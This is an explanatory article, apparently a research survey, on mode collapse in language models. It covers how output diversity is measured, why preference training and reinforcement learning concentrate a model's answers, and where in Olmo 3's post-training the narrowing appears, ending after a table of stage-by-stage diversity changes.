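# Mode collapse in language models and whether the spread of open-weight models counteracts it

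## What mode collapse means and how diversity is measured

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a generative model's output to a few answers when many others would be as good. Someone who asks a chatbot for a metaphor about time will probably read that time is a river, and will probably get the same metaphor by asking again in a new conversation. Each answer is fine on its own, but the repetition is a problem for people who need variety, such as a novelist looking for an image nobody else has used, or a research group that sets a hundred AI agents on one problem and hopes they will try different things.

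Meta, Google, Alibaba and many smaller groups publish open-weight language models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. This could counteract mode collapse in two ways. The models might differ enough from one another that together they cover a wide range of answers, even if each one is narrow. Access to the weights might also let people widen the range of a single model's output. Both ideas are plausible, but testing either one requires defining precisely what has narrowed and measuring it.

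### A model as a probability distribution

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can yield different answers. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so for a given prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over possible answers. If the prompt asks for a metaphor about time, and answers comparing time to a river have a combined probability of 80%, about 80 of every 100 sampled answers will make that comparison. The "mode" in "mode collapse" is the statistical term for a peak in such a distribution.

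Users can reshape the distribution with a setting called temperature. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. Lower values sharpen the distribution, and as T approaches zero the most probable token is always chosen. Higher values flatten it. For example, suppose a model completes "time is a" with "river" 80% of the time and with four other words 5% of the time each. At a temperature of 2, "river" drops to 50% and each of the others rises to 12.5%. A high temperature is an imperfect remedy for mode collapse because a real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, most of them nonsense in any given place, and their probabilities rise too.

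The standard measure of spread is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over all answers and p is each answer's share. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. One that gives K answers equally often has an entropy of ln K, the highest possible for K answers. The river model has an entropy of 0.78, which is hard to interpret without one more step, described below.

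### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. Because real text can continue in many ways, the best prediction spreads probability over many continuations, and a base model's output roughly reproduces the mix in its data. A base model is also a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

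Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers to instructions. Most training recipes then use preference optimization. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains that nobody has a workable formula for good text, so developers rely on human judgements. In RLHF, they collect people's comparisons of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers can also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation. Reinforcement learning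 often includes a KL penalty, a term in the objective that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from.

The sequence is visible in Olmo 3, a family of open models, because its developers released a copy from each stage along with the training data. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Think and Instruct lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while the RL-Zero line goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Such openness is unusual, and developers of open-weight models often keep the training data private. Anyone with the weights can still make a derivative by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, works even when the other model's weights are secret.

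### From image generators to chatbots

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design from 2014, one neural network (the generator) makes images and another (the discriminator) tries to tell them from real ones. Training rewards the generator only for fooling the discriminator. If convincing pictures of the digit 1 are enough to do that, the generator can end up drawing only 1s, even though its training images contained all ten digits.

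*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture by an author writing as janus, popularised the phrase for language models. It compared two models that OpenAI then offered, the base model davinci and the instruction-following model text-davinci-002. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer to the question, often with more than 99% probability on each successive token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it heavily favoured 97. The base model's choices were fairly even, with a slight lean towards 42.

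Janus also tried raising the temperature. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the text stayed close to the usual template at first but soon broke down into word salad. Changing the temperature never changes how a model ranks the options, and text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to the base model's, so no temperature could have turned one distribution into the other. Editing a half-finished answer didn't help much either. The model would incorporate the edit and then drift back, sometimes to a word-for-word identical last sentence. Janus called such end points attractors.

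The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, which was wrong for the main examples. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. OpenAI's documentation later described its training as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* makes the same distinction between text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF.

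RLHF could still have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. A commenter under the update asked Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, which models wrote the highly rated outputs, and Leike answered that they were a mix of previously trained models, with few or no samples from base models. If some of those were RLHF models, which nobody outside OpenAI could check, fine-tuning on their outputs could have made text-davinci-002 similarly narrow.

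*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from Conjecture, ran some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003. The model did not show the fixation on 97, and across a handful of prompts the base model's entropy was not reliably higher than the other models'. Conjecture argued that this was unsurprising because the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such constraint. The essayist Gwern Branwen disagreed in a reply to the post, saying that anyone who asked text-davinci-003 for more than a few poems would find its output strikingly narrow, and that next-token entropy was probably the wrong thing to measure.

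Gwern's example was an anecdote from the original post about a model that OpenAI staff had trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories all ended at a wedding party. Such a model might look as unpredictable as any other when measured token by token, because there are countless ways to word a story that ends at a wedding. A few prompts on models with undisclosed training could not settle what causes the collapse, and the follow-up's author added that GPT-4's technical report did show RLHF lowering entropy on some tasks. The objection about measurement has held up better, because a measure of diversity has to consider what whole answers mean.

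### What the term leaves out

The phrase has since been used more broadly. *Generative AI mode collapse*, on Gwern's website, applies it to any loss of variety after post-training in text or images, including the recognisable "look" of an image generator. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) counts training on synthetic data among its causes. Including this cause makes mode collapse easy to confuse with model collapse, the degradation of models trained repeatedly on machine-generated text. The two can produce similar symptoms, but mode collapse doesn't require machine-generated text and can appear within a single round of post-training.

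Concentration is also often correct. A model that always names Paris as France's capital has not collapsed in any useful sense, and more variety would only add errors. A fair test therefore needs questions with many good answers. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such prompts for *NoveltyBench*, including requests to roll a make-believe 20-sided die, name a capital city in Africa and tell a riddle. They took another 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations, using GPT-4o to filter out requests that did not allow several valid answers. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 85% of a sample of 100. The vast majority of real requests did not allow several valid answers, so mode collapse does not affect much of people's everyday use of chatbots.

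The time metaphor is an intermediate case. It has no right answer, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that a model that often makes this comparison might have a pathology or might be faithfully copying human habit. Only human answers to the same prompt can distinguish the two, and these are getting hard to collect. In a small pilot with paid participants, Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

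### Measuring how alike two answers are

Scoring answers one at a time cannot reveal mode collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) observes that during reinforcement learning, the reward can rise and each output can look excellent while the range of outputs shrinks. Every measure of diversity therefore uses a set of answers to the same prompt.

The simplest measures count shared words or strings of characters. They take little compute, but they miss similar ideas expressed in different words, such as "time is a river" and "the hours flow downstream", which have no words in common. Most researchers now use embedding similarity instead. A separate model, the encoder, turns each text into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is a rough score of similarity,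 which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated texts.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare answers both within a model and between models. Within a model, it averages the similarity over all pairs of the model's answers to a prompt. Between two models, it pairs each of 50 answers from one with each of 50 from the other and averages over the 2,500 pairs. In both cases, lower similarity means higher diversity.

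Cosine similarity is hard to interpret because answers to one prompt share a topic and a register, which already raises the score. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of about 0.11 for answers to different prompts and about 0.70 to 0.72 for answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, so the meaning of even a 0.8 is open to dispute. The result also depends on the encoder, the formula and any cut-off. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) applied two published embedding measures to the same sets of 990 ideas. On the first, 47.8% of GPT-4o's ideas were unique, compared with 98.8% of the human ones. On the second, which runs from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 6.9 and people scored 11.6. People did better on both measures, but the paper does not identify any single gap as the true one.

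### Counting ideas

An alternative is to sort answers into groups that express the same idea and count the groups. The count depends on how "the same" is defined. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this standard, two stories with the same plot but different character names are one idea. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small model on 1,000 of them. The model matched the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs, which is accurate enough for comparing language models but not for relying on any single classification.

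Each model's score was the number of distinct answers in ten draws. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Both models date from 2024, and their scores are included here mainly to illustrate the method.

Counting distinct answers has two weaknesses. It ignores proportions, so a model that gives five answers equally often gets the same count as one that gives a single answer 96% of the time and four others 1% each, provided the sample is large enough to include the rare answers. The count also depends on sample size, since larger samples include more rare answers.

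### The effective number

Ecologists faced the first problem when they compared forests by the species in them. They solved it by exponentiating the entropy. The result, called the effective number, is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy, and Tuomisto (2017) recommends it as a practical definition of diversity. Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that entropies are not diversities, and that converting them to effective numbers makes them behave as people expect diversity to behave.

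Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, carried the idea over to factual claims in language models' answers, and their derivation is short. With K answers of equal share, the entropy is ln K, and exp(ln K) = K. Any unevenness pulls the figure below K. Ratios also mean what they seem to mean, so a model with an effective number of 20 is twice as diverse as one with 10. Raw entropy has no such property, because it grows only with the logarithm. For the river model the sum goes as follows:

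H = −(0.8 × ln 0.8) − 4 × (0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.18 + 0.60 = 0.78

exp(0.78) ≈ 2.2

Five metaphors occur, but the variety is only that of 2.2 equally common ones.

To apply this to free text, Wright and colleagues had a language model break each answer into separate claims, then put two claims into one group when each implied the other. They also corrected for sample size. If many claims in a sample appear only once, a good part of the distribution is probably still unseen. They estimated that unseen part for each model from the claims that appeared once or twice, then trimmed the samples until all covered the same proportion of their distributions. Taking the same number of claims from every model instead would understate the diversity of the more diverse models, whose rare claims take longer to appear.

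The effective number can also hide how dominant the top answer is. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a value near 2 can come from two equally common answers or from one dominant answer with a tail of rare ones, so they report the top answer's share beside it. In a real counterpart to the river model, they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% included a river, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 responses gave several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 that gave a single metaphor, rivers held 85.1% and the effective number was 1.86. How a researcher treats hedged answers can therefore change the effective number more than threefold.

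### Variety that is worth having

Random strings of letters would score highly on most of the measures above. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li et al., 2025) therefore counts only variety among answers that meet a quality standard, which it calls effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, the score is the number of different valid answers divided by the number of answers generated.

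Computer programs make this easy to test, since running a program shows whether it works and what it does. The researchers wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs per task from base models and their post-trained versions. A program was valid if it ran on all test inputs without error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every input. For creative writing, where no such test exists, a language model judged quality and similarity.

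The choice of measure reversed the result. By embedding distance, the preference-tuned models were less diverse than the base models, as most earlier work had found. By effective semantic diversity they were more diverse, because so many of the base models' programs failed to run. Among valid programs alone, however, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models with only supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a base model writes 4 working programs out of 32, all different, and its tuned version writes 30 that fall into 8 kinds. The tuned model produces twice as many kinds of working program but repeats itself far more. Someone who wants usable programs would care more about the number of kinds, but the repetition matters more for studying mode collapse, and a single score that combines validity and diversity hides it.

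The choice of formula also affects the score. Shypula and colleagues also use a version that compares answers in pairs, and for programs it treats a valid and an invalid one as fully different. A model that wrote the same working program 16 times and 16 broken ones would score about 0.52 out of 1 on this version but 1/32 on the simple count, though it had produced only one distinct working program. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) builds correctness into entropy by giving wrong answers a contribution of zero, and states that the result mixes how often a model is right with how varied its right answers are.

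*NoveltyBench* also includes a score that combines diversity and quality. It assumes a user who, after each answer, has an 80% chance of asking for another. A repeated idea earns nothing, and a new one earns its quality rating. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open-weight model, produced the most distinct answers of the 20 models tested, 6.74 out of 10, but scored only 2.81 on this scale. GPT-4o scored 3.27 with 2.88 distinct answers. Much of the small model's variety was evidently of low quality. Google's Gemma 2 2B, also small and open-weight, had the best score, 4.63, with 5.66 distinct answers, so greater variety does not always mean lower quality.

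The many measures of diversity tend to rise and fall together. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared scores from a judging model, from embeddings and from overlapping word sequences over 60 experimental conditions. Their diversity scores were moderately correlated (0.55 to 0.67), and agreement was weaker for individual sets of ten answers. Human ratings cannot easily settle the disagreements. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that they are costly, feasible only for small sets of texts and easily influenced by the quality of the texts. When several measures rank two models the same way, the ranking is probably right, but the size of the gap is much less reliable.

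### One model, ten models

Diversity can be measured for a single model or for a group of models, and one can be high while the other is low. Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers to a prompt differ from each other. Between-model diversity is how much different models' answers differ. Pooled diversity is the variety in all the models' answers combined, which is what a society that uses many models gets.

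Ecologists have the same problem when they compare species in one forest with species in a whole region. They call within-group diversity alpha, between-group diversity beta and pooled diversity gamma. For effective numbers, the usual rule is that pooled diversity equals within-model diversity times between-model diversity. Gregorius (2020), in *Factorization of joint metacommunity diversity into its marginal components*, objects that there are many ways to average over unequal communities, and the choice affects the split. The examples below avoid this difficulty by giving all ten models the same within-model diversity and the same number of users. Between-model diversity then ranges from 1, when all models have identical distributions, to 10, when no two models share an answer.

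| Ten models asked for a metaphor about time | Within one model | Between models | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answers "river" 80% of the time and the same four others 5% each | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Each answers "river" 80% of the time, with four others of its own at 5% each | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Each always gives one answer, different from the other models' | 1 | 10 | 10 |

More models restore variety only if they collapse to different answers. In the first row, the nine extra models add no variety, because a user who switches from one to another gets the same river metaphor and the same few alternatives. Each model in the last row is less varied on its own, since it is fully collapsed and gives only one metaphor, but together the models offer ten equally common metaphors.

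The middle row is the most relevant to claims about real models. Pooling the models raises the effective number of metaphors only from 2.2 to 3.4, because they agree on the common answer and differ in their rare ones. A plain count would rise from five for any single model to 41 for the pool, making the pool look much more diverse than it is.

Unequal use reduces the benefit further. If 91% of people used one of the ten single-answer models and 1% used each of the others, the pool would still contain ten metaphors, but the effective number would fall from 10 to about 1.6.

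## Why preference training and reinforcement learning concentrate a model's answers

Whether ten collapsed models give the same answer or different ones depends partly on what made them collapse. Researchers have attributed collapse to the training objective, the preferences of the people who rate answers, and the way training updates reinforce whatever a model already produces most often. These explanations rest on different assumptions and don't always predict the same dominant answer, but they are easy to confuse because each predicts that a popular answer will become more popular.

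### The objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning gives each answer y a reward R(y), a number that comes from a reward model or a checking program. If training only maximized the average reward, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, warned that naive maximization unavoidably has this effect, which they called distribution collapse. Adding the KL penalty changes the quantity that training maximizes to

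Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, and q(y) is the probability that the reference model does. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which grows as p moves away from q, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

Finding the maximum takes only some rearranging. Define a new distribution

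g(y) = q(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing R(y) in terms of g(y) turns the whole objective into β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / g(y)). The first term is a constant. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between p and g, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore g itself. In the Bayesian reading that Korbak and colleagues recommend, the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. DPO has the same optimum.

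Comparing two answers makes Z cancel:

g(A) / g(B) = q(A) / q(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B)) / β)

The first factor is the ratio of the probabilities that the reference model assigns to the two answers. The second depends only on the gap between the answers' rewards, divided by β.

### Small gaps in reward, large gaps in probability

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one earns a reward 0.1 higher than the other. With β = 0.05, the exponential factor is e² ≈ 7.4, so the optimal shares are about 88% and 12%. Other values of β give very different results:

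| β | Answer with the higher reward | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

These figures depend only on the reward gap divided by β, and a gap of 0.1 might be large for one reward model and trivial for another. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, avoid this problem by starting from the raters' preferences. Reward models usually assume that the gap between two rewards equals the log of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other, in which case the optimum raises those odds to the power 1/β. If 80% of raters prefer answer A, the odds are 4 to 1. With β = 0.1 they become 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one, and the model gives A 99.9999% of the time. Even a 55/45 split among raters becomes about 88/12 in the model's answers.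 Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and smaller values would concentrate the answers further.

Some of this exaggeration may be useful. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably random error, which a model should ignore. A model has less reason to ignore the minority when raters disagree because they like different metaphors.

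Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, while Conjecture argues that the penalty protects an RLHF model by keeping it close to its starting point. The two claims are compatible because the penalty combines a bonus for entropy with a term that discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model. A single number, β, sets the strength of both, so when developers keep β small to let the reward change the model, the entropy bonus is small too. Removing the penalty would reduce diversity further. Slocum and colleagues instead weight its two parts separately. With an entropy weight of 1, the optimal model reproduces the split in raters' preferences, adjusted for the reference model's own leanings.

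### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective itself causes models to lose diversity. If g, the distribution that maximizes the objective, puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a perfect optimizer will produce a model that does the same. People often treat lost diversity as a failure of training that better exploration or more compute might fix, but a better optimizer will just reach that result more reliably.

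They show that this happens in two common settings. When rewards differ and β is small, the exponential factor strongly favours the answer with the higher reward. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes that answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally likely under the reference model. When rewards are equal, as they usually are for correct answers in RLVR, the exponential factor is 1 whatever the value of β, so the ratio between two answers stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra 30% of the time, solves it with geometry 2% of the time and otherwise gets it wrong. Once training has removed the wrong answers, it uses algebra about 94% of the time and geometry 6%, which is still a ratio of 15 to 1.

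"Collapse" is a strong word for what happens when answers earn equal rewards. The optimum then preserves any imbalance in the reference model without adding to it, so answers that were equally likely before training would remain so. The claim that the objective itself narrows a model is more convincing where rewards vary.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer the optimum favours. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, an answer with a reward of 0.75 started out about 6.7 times as likely as an answer with a reward of 1. The optimum favours the initially likelier answer when β is above roughly 0.13 and the better-rewarded one when β is below it. The two are equally likely only at that exact value, so tuning β is a poor way to keep both. Some researchers had hoped to preserve variety by reversing the direction of the KL divergence, so that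 it penalizes a model for dropping answers that the reference model gives. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this version also leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which appears to contradict all this, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never turn up in anyone's samples.

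GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that g is even across good answers. Their method uses the good answer most likely under the reference model as an anchor, and gives each rarer good answer a bonus of β times the log of how many times rarer it is than the anchor. In the example above, with β = 0.05, geometry would get a bonus of 0.05 × ln 15 ≈ 0.14, exactly enough to bring it level with algebra.

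They tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, using creative prompts and a reward model. The better of two variants averaged 4.62 distinct answers per prompt and a standard method averaged 3.96, each with a standard error of about 0.25. But the model averaged 4.01 before training, so the standard method barely reduced its variety. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the remedy adds variety than that ordinary training removes it.

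### Raters who prefer the familiar

The formula takes rewards as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, which takes its title from a prompting method, look at where the rewards come from. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read text as truer. If raters share these habits, they will reward an answer partly for being typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues write this as

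R(y) = true quality + α ln q(y)

where the log-probability under a base model stands in for familiarity and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) Substituting this reward into the optimum adds a factor of exp(α ln q(y) / β), which is the same as q(y) to the power α/β. The result is

g(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

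Among answers of equal true quality, the last factor cancels, leaving the reference distribution raised to a power greater than 1. For example, if three equally good answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and α is three times β, the power is 4. The fourth powers of the shares are 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, and rescaling them to add up to one gives about 87%, 11% and 2%. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.6. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 would have the same effect if software could apply it to whole answers instead of single tokens.

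In this explanation, mode collapse comes from the preference data. Even if the reward model and the optimizer were both perfect, the reward model would learn the raters' bias and the optimizer would train the language model to match it.

To look for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues needed pairs of answers that were equally good but differed in how typical they were. They took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The team computed how likely each answer was under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted α to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer whose likelihood advantage was one standard deviation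 larger had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

They then drew 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The ratings in these data do seem to favor likely text. It is less certain that this is a bias, because equally correct answers can differ in quality. Likelier text may also be clearer or better organized, and a helpfulness rating should reward that. The four additional datasets do not control even for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of them, UltraFeedback, so those ratings cannot be used to show what people prefer.

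The size of the effect is even harder to establish. The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but the estimate of α uses the average per token. Inserting 0.57 into the formula with β = 0.1 gives a power of 6.7, which would be drastic. But for a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only 0.00285 on the total, and the power drops to about 1.03. How much narrowing that causes depends on how widely the probabilities of whole answers vary. The data support the direction of the effect much better than any particular power. The formula also gives a single power only if the base model used to measure familiarity is the reference model in the KL penalty, and developers often use a model that has already gone through SFT as the reference.

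Models now do much of the rating that people used to do, so the bias could compound. Post-training might make a model write more predictably and also teach it to prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two open 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each training stage write short stories and judge pairs of stories from the other family. The writing did become more predictable after post-training. As measured with a base model from the other family, the post-trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr.

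After training, the judges were asked which of two stories was better. No judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story had grown by as much as one percentage point, although the data could not rule out growth of about five points on the most dissimilar pairs. This is somewhat reassuring about compounding, at least in small models, but it doesn't test the original claim, which is about human raters.

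### How the leading answer pulls away

GX-Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't predict the result of one of their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. At the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have been the same as before training. But in all but one of the ordinary runs, across a range of β values and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had produced more often from the start. The formula describes only where training should end, so we have to look at the individual updates to explain this result.

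TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had already suspected the updates. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the mathematics for a simplified model that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes and has no KL penalty. Training raises or lowers each outcome's score, from which the model computes its probabilities, at a rate equal to the outcome's current probability times its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. For two outcomes A and B, this gives

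rate of change of ln(p(A) / p(B)) = p(A) × advantage of A − p(B) × advantage of B

The probabilities appear on the right because a model is rewarded only for answers it produces, so a common answer is updated more often. Suppose A and B are both correct and earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the model gives A 30% of the time and B 10%. The average reward is 0.4, so both advantages are 0.6. A gets a push of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and B gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A's lead therefore grows, although A is no better than B, and its larger share then gives it a larger push.

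Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but their equation doesn't fully support that claim when rewards are equal. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1, both advantages shrink towards zero and the leading answer gains ever more slowly. A model that already gave only correct answers would not change at all. They also state that the equation holds with a KL penalty, but the objective in their proof doesn't include one. Adding it would pull the model back towards the reference model's ratio, though only weakly when β is small.

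Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, make a more careful version of the argument, explicitly setting β to zero. They point out that without the penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer and one that spreads its probability evenly over all correct answers both earn the maximum under the RLVR objective. Which of the two results therefore depends on the path of training.

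They trace that path for GRPO, a popular method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. An answer whose probability is well below one over the group size will usually be missing from the group. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 1.6% of groups of 16. A missing answer gets no reinforcement and loses probability as other answers gain it, so it has little chance of recovering. In a toy simulation, three correct outputs started with equal probabilities. Random sampling put one of them slightly ahead, and GRPO amplified the lead until that output had taken over.

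### Rewarding rare answers more

Sinha and colleagues propose a correction called inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by that answer's probability. In practice, they estimate the probability from the group of sampled answers. If 12 of 16 sampled answers are A and 4 are B, each A has its reward divided by 0.75 and each B by 0.25, so A and B each receive a total credit of 16 instead of 12 and 4. The simplified model then settles on shares proportional to reward, which makes equally good answers equally common. But an answer that earns half the reward of another still ends up half as common, so the method suits pass-or-fail rewards better than graded ones.

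Sinha and colleagues tested the correction on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known list of valid answers, by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. On puzzles that ask for block structures matching a view from above, the model trained with ordinary GRPO found 31.6% of the valid structures, and the model trained with the correction found 90.0%. The correction also raised the share of valid answers found from 16.0% to 43.9% on puzzles about causal graphs and from 9.5% to 60.7% on puzzles about logical expressions. These runs included a KL penalty, so the correction helps outside the idealized setting of the proof.

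On the causal puzzles, however, the results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the lower limit on the estimated probability. The method also requires counting how often each answer occurs, which is easy for a graph with four nodes but hard for stories.

Lochab and colleagues add a term to GRPO to make a model's correct answers more equally likely. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics and measured the share of problems each solved at least once in 64 attempts. The average share was 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. First-attempt accuracy stayed about the same for the two larger models and fell by 2 points for the smallest.

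*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also changes the reward, adding a bonus for answers that pass a quality threshold and differ from the others in their group. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades, and the retrained version gave 40 when prompted in the special way it had learned. All these changes to the reward increase variety, which is good evidence that ordinary rewards are part of the problem. It doesn't show which explanation is right, because a bonus for rare answers would work equally well against a biased rater and a self-reinforcing update.

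### Where the explanations disagree

These mechanisms can all operate in the same training run, but some apply only to certain kinds of training. Typicality bias cannot explain narrowing in RLVR, where a program that checks equations does not favor familiar prose, but self-reinforcing updates can. In RLHF, removing the raters' bias would bring the power in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' formula back to 1, but the optimal policy would still turn a 55/45 preference into an 88/12 split. Cleaner preference data would therefore help less than one would expect from their argument alone.

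None of the derivations covers supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward to maximize. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. Depending on the model and the dataset, the fine-tuned model's outputs can be less or more varied than the target data.

The explanations also differ on which answer comes to dominate, which affects whether more models would add variety. If raters favour the familiar, the base model's most typical answer dominates, and base models that learned from similar text would collapse to the same one. The equal-reward optimum also keeps the reference model's most likely answer first. Self-reinforcing updates usually favour the early leader too, but when several answers start out nearly level, chance can determine which one dominates, and two models with identical training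 recipes could settle on different ones. Chance would rarely displace a metaphor that starts as far ahead as the river, so separately trained models are more likely to diverge on questions where no answer has a large initial lead.

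## Where in training the narrowing appears

Early evidence came from comparing aligned models with less heavily trained ones. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced variety both among a model's answers to one prompt and across its answers to different prompts. West and Potts (2025) found that base models beat aligned models at tasks that call for randomness or creativity. These results show that post-training contributes to the narrowing, but not which stage is responsible.

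### Three routes from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested 13 checkpoints of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models from different stages of training, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They drew 16 answers per prompt, removed any reasoning text, and averaged the embedding distance between the final answers.

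All the checkpoints start from the same base model. The Think line's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line's SFT data contained no reasoning and came from more sources, including several versions of GPT. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. RL-Zero has no figures for SFT and DPO because it skipped both.

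| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

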